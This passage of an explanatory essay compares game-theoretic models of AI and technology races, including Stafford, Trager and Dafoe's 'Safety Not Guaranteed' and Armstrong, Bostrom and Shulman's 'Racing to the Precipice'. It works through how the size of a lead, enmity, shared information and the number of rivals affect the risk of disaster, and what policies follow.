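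The Figure 3 example supports helping the laggard catch up when enmity is 0.9. If the laggard does catch up, the overall disaster risk falls from 41% to 7%. Even the leader is slightly better off, with its expected payoff rising from −0.51 to −0.49, because the reduced danger outweighs the loss of its lead. The leader would still much prefer a rival that stayed behind and did nothing.

Helping a laggard catch up only partway can increase the risk. Suppose low-tech performance is 0.12 instead of 0.14. The laggard's attempt then has only a 1% chance of winning, so it waits even at an enmity of 0.9, and the overall risk is about 8%. If its weapon improves just enough to raise low-tech performance to 0.14, it starts to gamble and the risk rises to 41%. Stafford and colleagues warn of this when they discuss a world where great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Stolen research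 might bring some laggards level with the leader, but it might also turn incapable laggards into capable ones.

The case for helping the leader is weaker. In the basic game, one more level gives the leader a safe and certain win. The second extension shows that without that perfectly safe level, a larger lead makes the race more dangerous when the laggard is hostile and capable. The policy is meant to discourage this kind of laggard, but a larger lead would make it give up only if the lead also reduced its chance of winning, an effect the model leaves out.

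Stafford and colleagues caution against reading their results as general advice to close or widen gaps. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity by building institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology. Unlike reducing enmity, changing the gap can raise the minimum risk, and whether it does depends on facts about the laggard that outsiders may not know. But a small reduction in enmity may have no effect. In the Figure 3 example, the laggard still gambles when enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but stops when it falls to 0.75.

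In late 2026 it was unclear how far China was behind the United States in AI. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, while Chan and Castillo reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that China seemed to be erasing the American lead. The two governments agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury secretary said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Washington also tightened its limits on China's access to chips that week. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model concerns technologies that states deploy against each other, and a lag between companies' AI models does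 not show how well either government understands a particular weapon.

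## How the model differs from other models of AI races

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe say it can be misleading to rely on the intuition that rivals cut the most corners when they are neck and neck. A formal model also supports this idea. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI and found that, when the teams know each other's strengths, a narrower lead means more danger. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published the report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it.

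### A race that ends in one move

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can compensate by taking fewer precautions, and going from full safety to none raises its score as much as one more unit of capability. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

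Suppose that all capabilities are public and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore stays out as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps its rival out. That level is Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80% risk of disaster, a lead of 0.4 means a 20% risk, and a lead of 0.5 or more means no risk. Two equally capable teams undercut each other until neither takes any precautions.

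Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer safety precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. The risk is always lowest when neither team knows any capabilities, but either of the other two cases can be the most dangerous. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

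More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. But adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

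### Why the two models disagree about close races

The two models disagree even though their rivals have the same preferences. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, victory is worth 0, defeat −e and disaster −1, which are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes nobody's choice. In both models, a disaster is also less likely the further a competitor stays below the limit of its ability, and reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

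Stafford and colleagues do not discuss the earlier model or list it in the references of their 2022 draft. Stafford and Trager do cite it in their companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, as an example of a static model with a known endpoint, which suggests part of the explanation.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose how careful to be only once and the highest score wins for certain, so a tied team wins by being slightly less careful than its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that holds back can still win later, because its rival's attempt may fail. Two tied states with low enmity can also wait until one of them masters the technology, which is impossible in the older model because one team always builds the AI.

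In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy its own version of the technology and cause a disaster, no matter how far ahead the leader is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team always loses, so its willingness to take risks affects the outcome only through the leader's response.

A model by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, helps to separate these assumptions. It keeps the single move but lets luck affect who wins. The leader's chance of winning is

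1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead is worth. If m is 5, a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 62% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' again.

The table compares the three models at an enmity of 0.9. In the first two rows, the leader has 0.5 more capability than its rival, and the risks are calculated from the papers' formulas. The third row is the Figure 3 example with low-tech performance at 0.14. The effect of closing the lead can be compared across models, though the size of the lead cannot.

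| Model | What each side chooses | Can it wait? | Risk with a leader | Risk when level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its level of safety, once | No | 44% | 100% |
| Emery and colleagues, m = 5 | Its level of safety, once | No | 41% | 56% |
| Stafford and colleagues | Which version to deploy, if any, in each period | Yes | 41% | 7% |

In the second row, the laggard has a 30% chance of winning, but the close race is still more dangerous, so giving the laggard a real chance is not enough to reverse the result. When the laggard catches up, it raises its safety from 36% to 44%, but the leader loses its advantage and lowers its safety from 69% to 44%. The leader's change matters more because the leader was more likely to win.

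In the Figure 3 example, the leader deploys its weaker version whether it is ahead or level, so only the laggard's behaviour changes. The leader's only possible response to losing its lead is to switch to the powerful version. This is not worthwhile, because it would raise the risk of an attempt from 1% to 11% but its chance of winning only from 13% to 14%. If the leader could give up a little safety for a worthwhile gain, as in the other two models, closing the gap might make it less careful too. Anyone who wants to help a laggard catch up therefore needs to know how the leader would react as well as how desperate the laggard is.

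*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about subsidies for computing power. If better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, a subsidy that brings two developers closer together leads both to cut corners on safety, so subsidising the more productive one is better. If better performance makes safety no harder, or even easier, close rivals can both stay careful, and subsidising the less productive developer can be the better choice. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because that developer can then be both far ahead and safe. By contrast, large leads can be dangerous in Stafford and colleagues' extension, in which no level of safety removes all risk.

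### What rivals know about each other

States in *Safety Not Guaranteed* always know how far their rival has got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of the Emery, Park and Trager model, examines races in which they do not. In that model, when capabilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply.

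Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. In the 2022 draft's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At lower values, a small advantage helps less, so most states that know their relative position choose more safety. States that know only their own capability cannot tell whether the race is close and remain more willing to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

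The model also allows the loser's carelessness to contribute to a disaster. The more it contributes, the more dangerous the race becomes. Emery and colleagues give two reasons. Losers tend to be less capable competitors that have cut more corners, and each side has less reason to be careful when safety also depends on the other. This brings the model closer to Stafford and colleagues' concern with laggards, although the competitors still make only one choice and cannot wait.

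### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager consider a different way to deal with a laggard. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to fund AI research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. The race ends when one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.

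Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing, unless the laggard is so far behind that it gives up.

A deal in which the leader shares its technology and the laggard gives up the race sometimes works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their example, both states accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. At three or more, the leader is too confident to share. The effect occurs only if ordinary AI advances are valuable enough to keep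 the laggard researching however far behind it is. When those advances are worth little, a distant laggard drops out without a deal.

Paying the laggard would not work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not seeking weapons.

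In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard that is a credible threat is useful because the threat gives the leader a reason to share. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the same kind of laggard may be the main source of danger. A period of research in *The IAEA Solution* is equally likely to cause a failure whichever state carries it out, so a laggard that catches up becomes no safer. The deal reduces risk by leaving only one state doing research.

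### Models from 2025 and 2026

In several recent models, companies choose how fast to develop AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states learn at a fixed pace, so extra competitors can affect only what they deploy and when.

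Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, if the total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on their number. In his illustrative calibration, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

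Gan's result on open source bears more directly on close races. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. They would stay level, and none could gain a lead by taking more risk. Competitors are also level in the most dangerous case of *Racing to the Precipice*, but a close race is dangerous there because one of them can still break the tie. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and leave some research private.

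Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first circulated in December 2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone. If a catastrophe would hurt a player equally whether it or its rival deployed the technology, the harm doesn't affect the player's choice between deploying and waiting. Players then deploy even when the expected value of doing so is negative once the risk is counted, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region because it gives more deployments a negative expected value without making players wait longer. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or giving the loser a share of the prize.

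Disasters are shared in *Safety Not Guaranteed* too, but their harm does not cancel out. With the values used earlier for the weaker version, two tied states wait for mastery if enmity is at most 0.2. If disasters were twice as bad and nothing else changed, they would wait at enmities up to 0.4 on the old scale. A state that waits avoids the risk of its own attempt, and if its rival also waits, the rival adds no risk. Tan's players assume the rival will press ahead, so holding back protects nobody. The size of the disaster therefore matters most when both sides might still hold back.

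In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may deploy too early to gain the advantage of moving first, but it may also delay to learn from its rivals' experiments. *Safety Not Guaranteed* leaves out this reason to delay, because neither state learns anything from a failed attempt. If a laggard could learn from the leader's failures, it would have more reason to hold back.

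In its treatment of laggards, *Safety Not Guaranteed* differs most from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. In their model, only the more advanced firm can create risk, so a laggard can develop at full speed without adding danger until it catches up. In the cautious equilibrium, the laggard does this, while a leader at the threshold slows to the pace at which the threshold rises. Once the two firms are level, both continue at that pace.

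Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects to happen after the laggard catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing at once (0.340 against 0.345, relative to its initial profits). If it expects both firms to hold back once they are level, slowing down is the better choice. A leader that starts too far above the threshold keeps racing whatever it expects, because it would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to disaster in the meantime.

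Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain this restraint without remembering past conduct, because a firm that abandons it gains a visible lead, to which its rival can respond. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a failed attempt leaves both knowledge levels unchanged, so a state whose plan depends only on those levels cannot respond to it. Restraint is harder for Fudenberg and Koh's firms to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. At intermediate levels of risk, they can then sustain it only if the capabilities are hidden for a short time, because a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival finds out.
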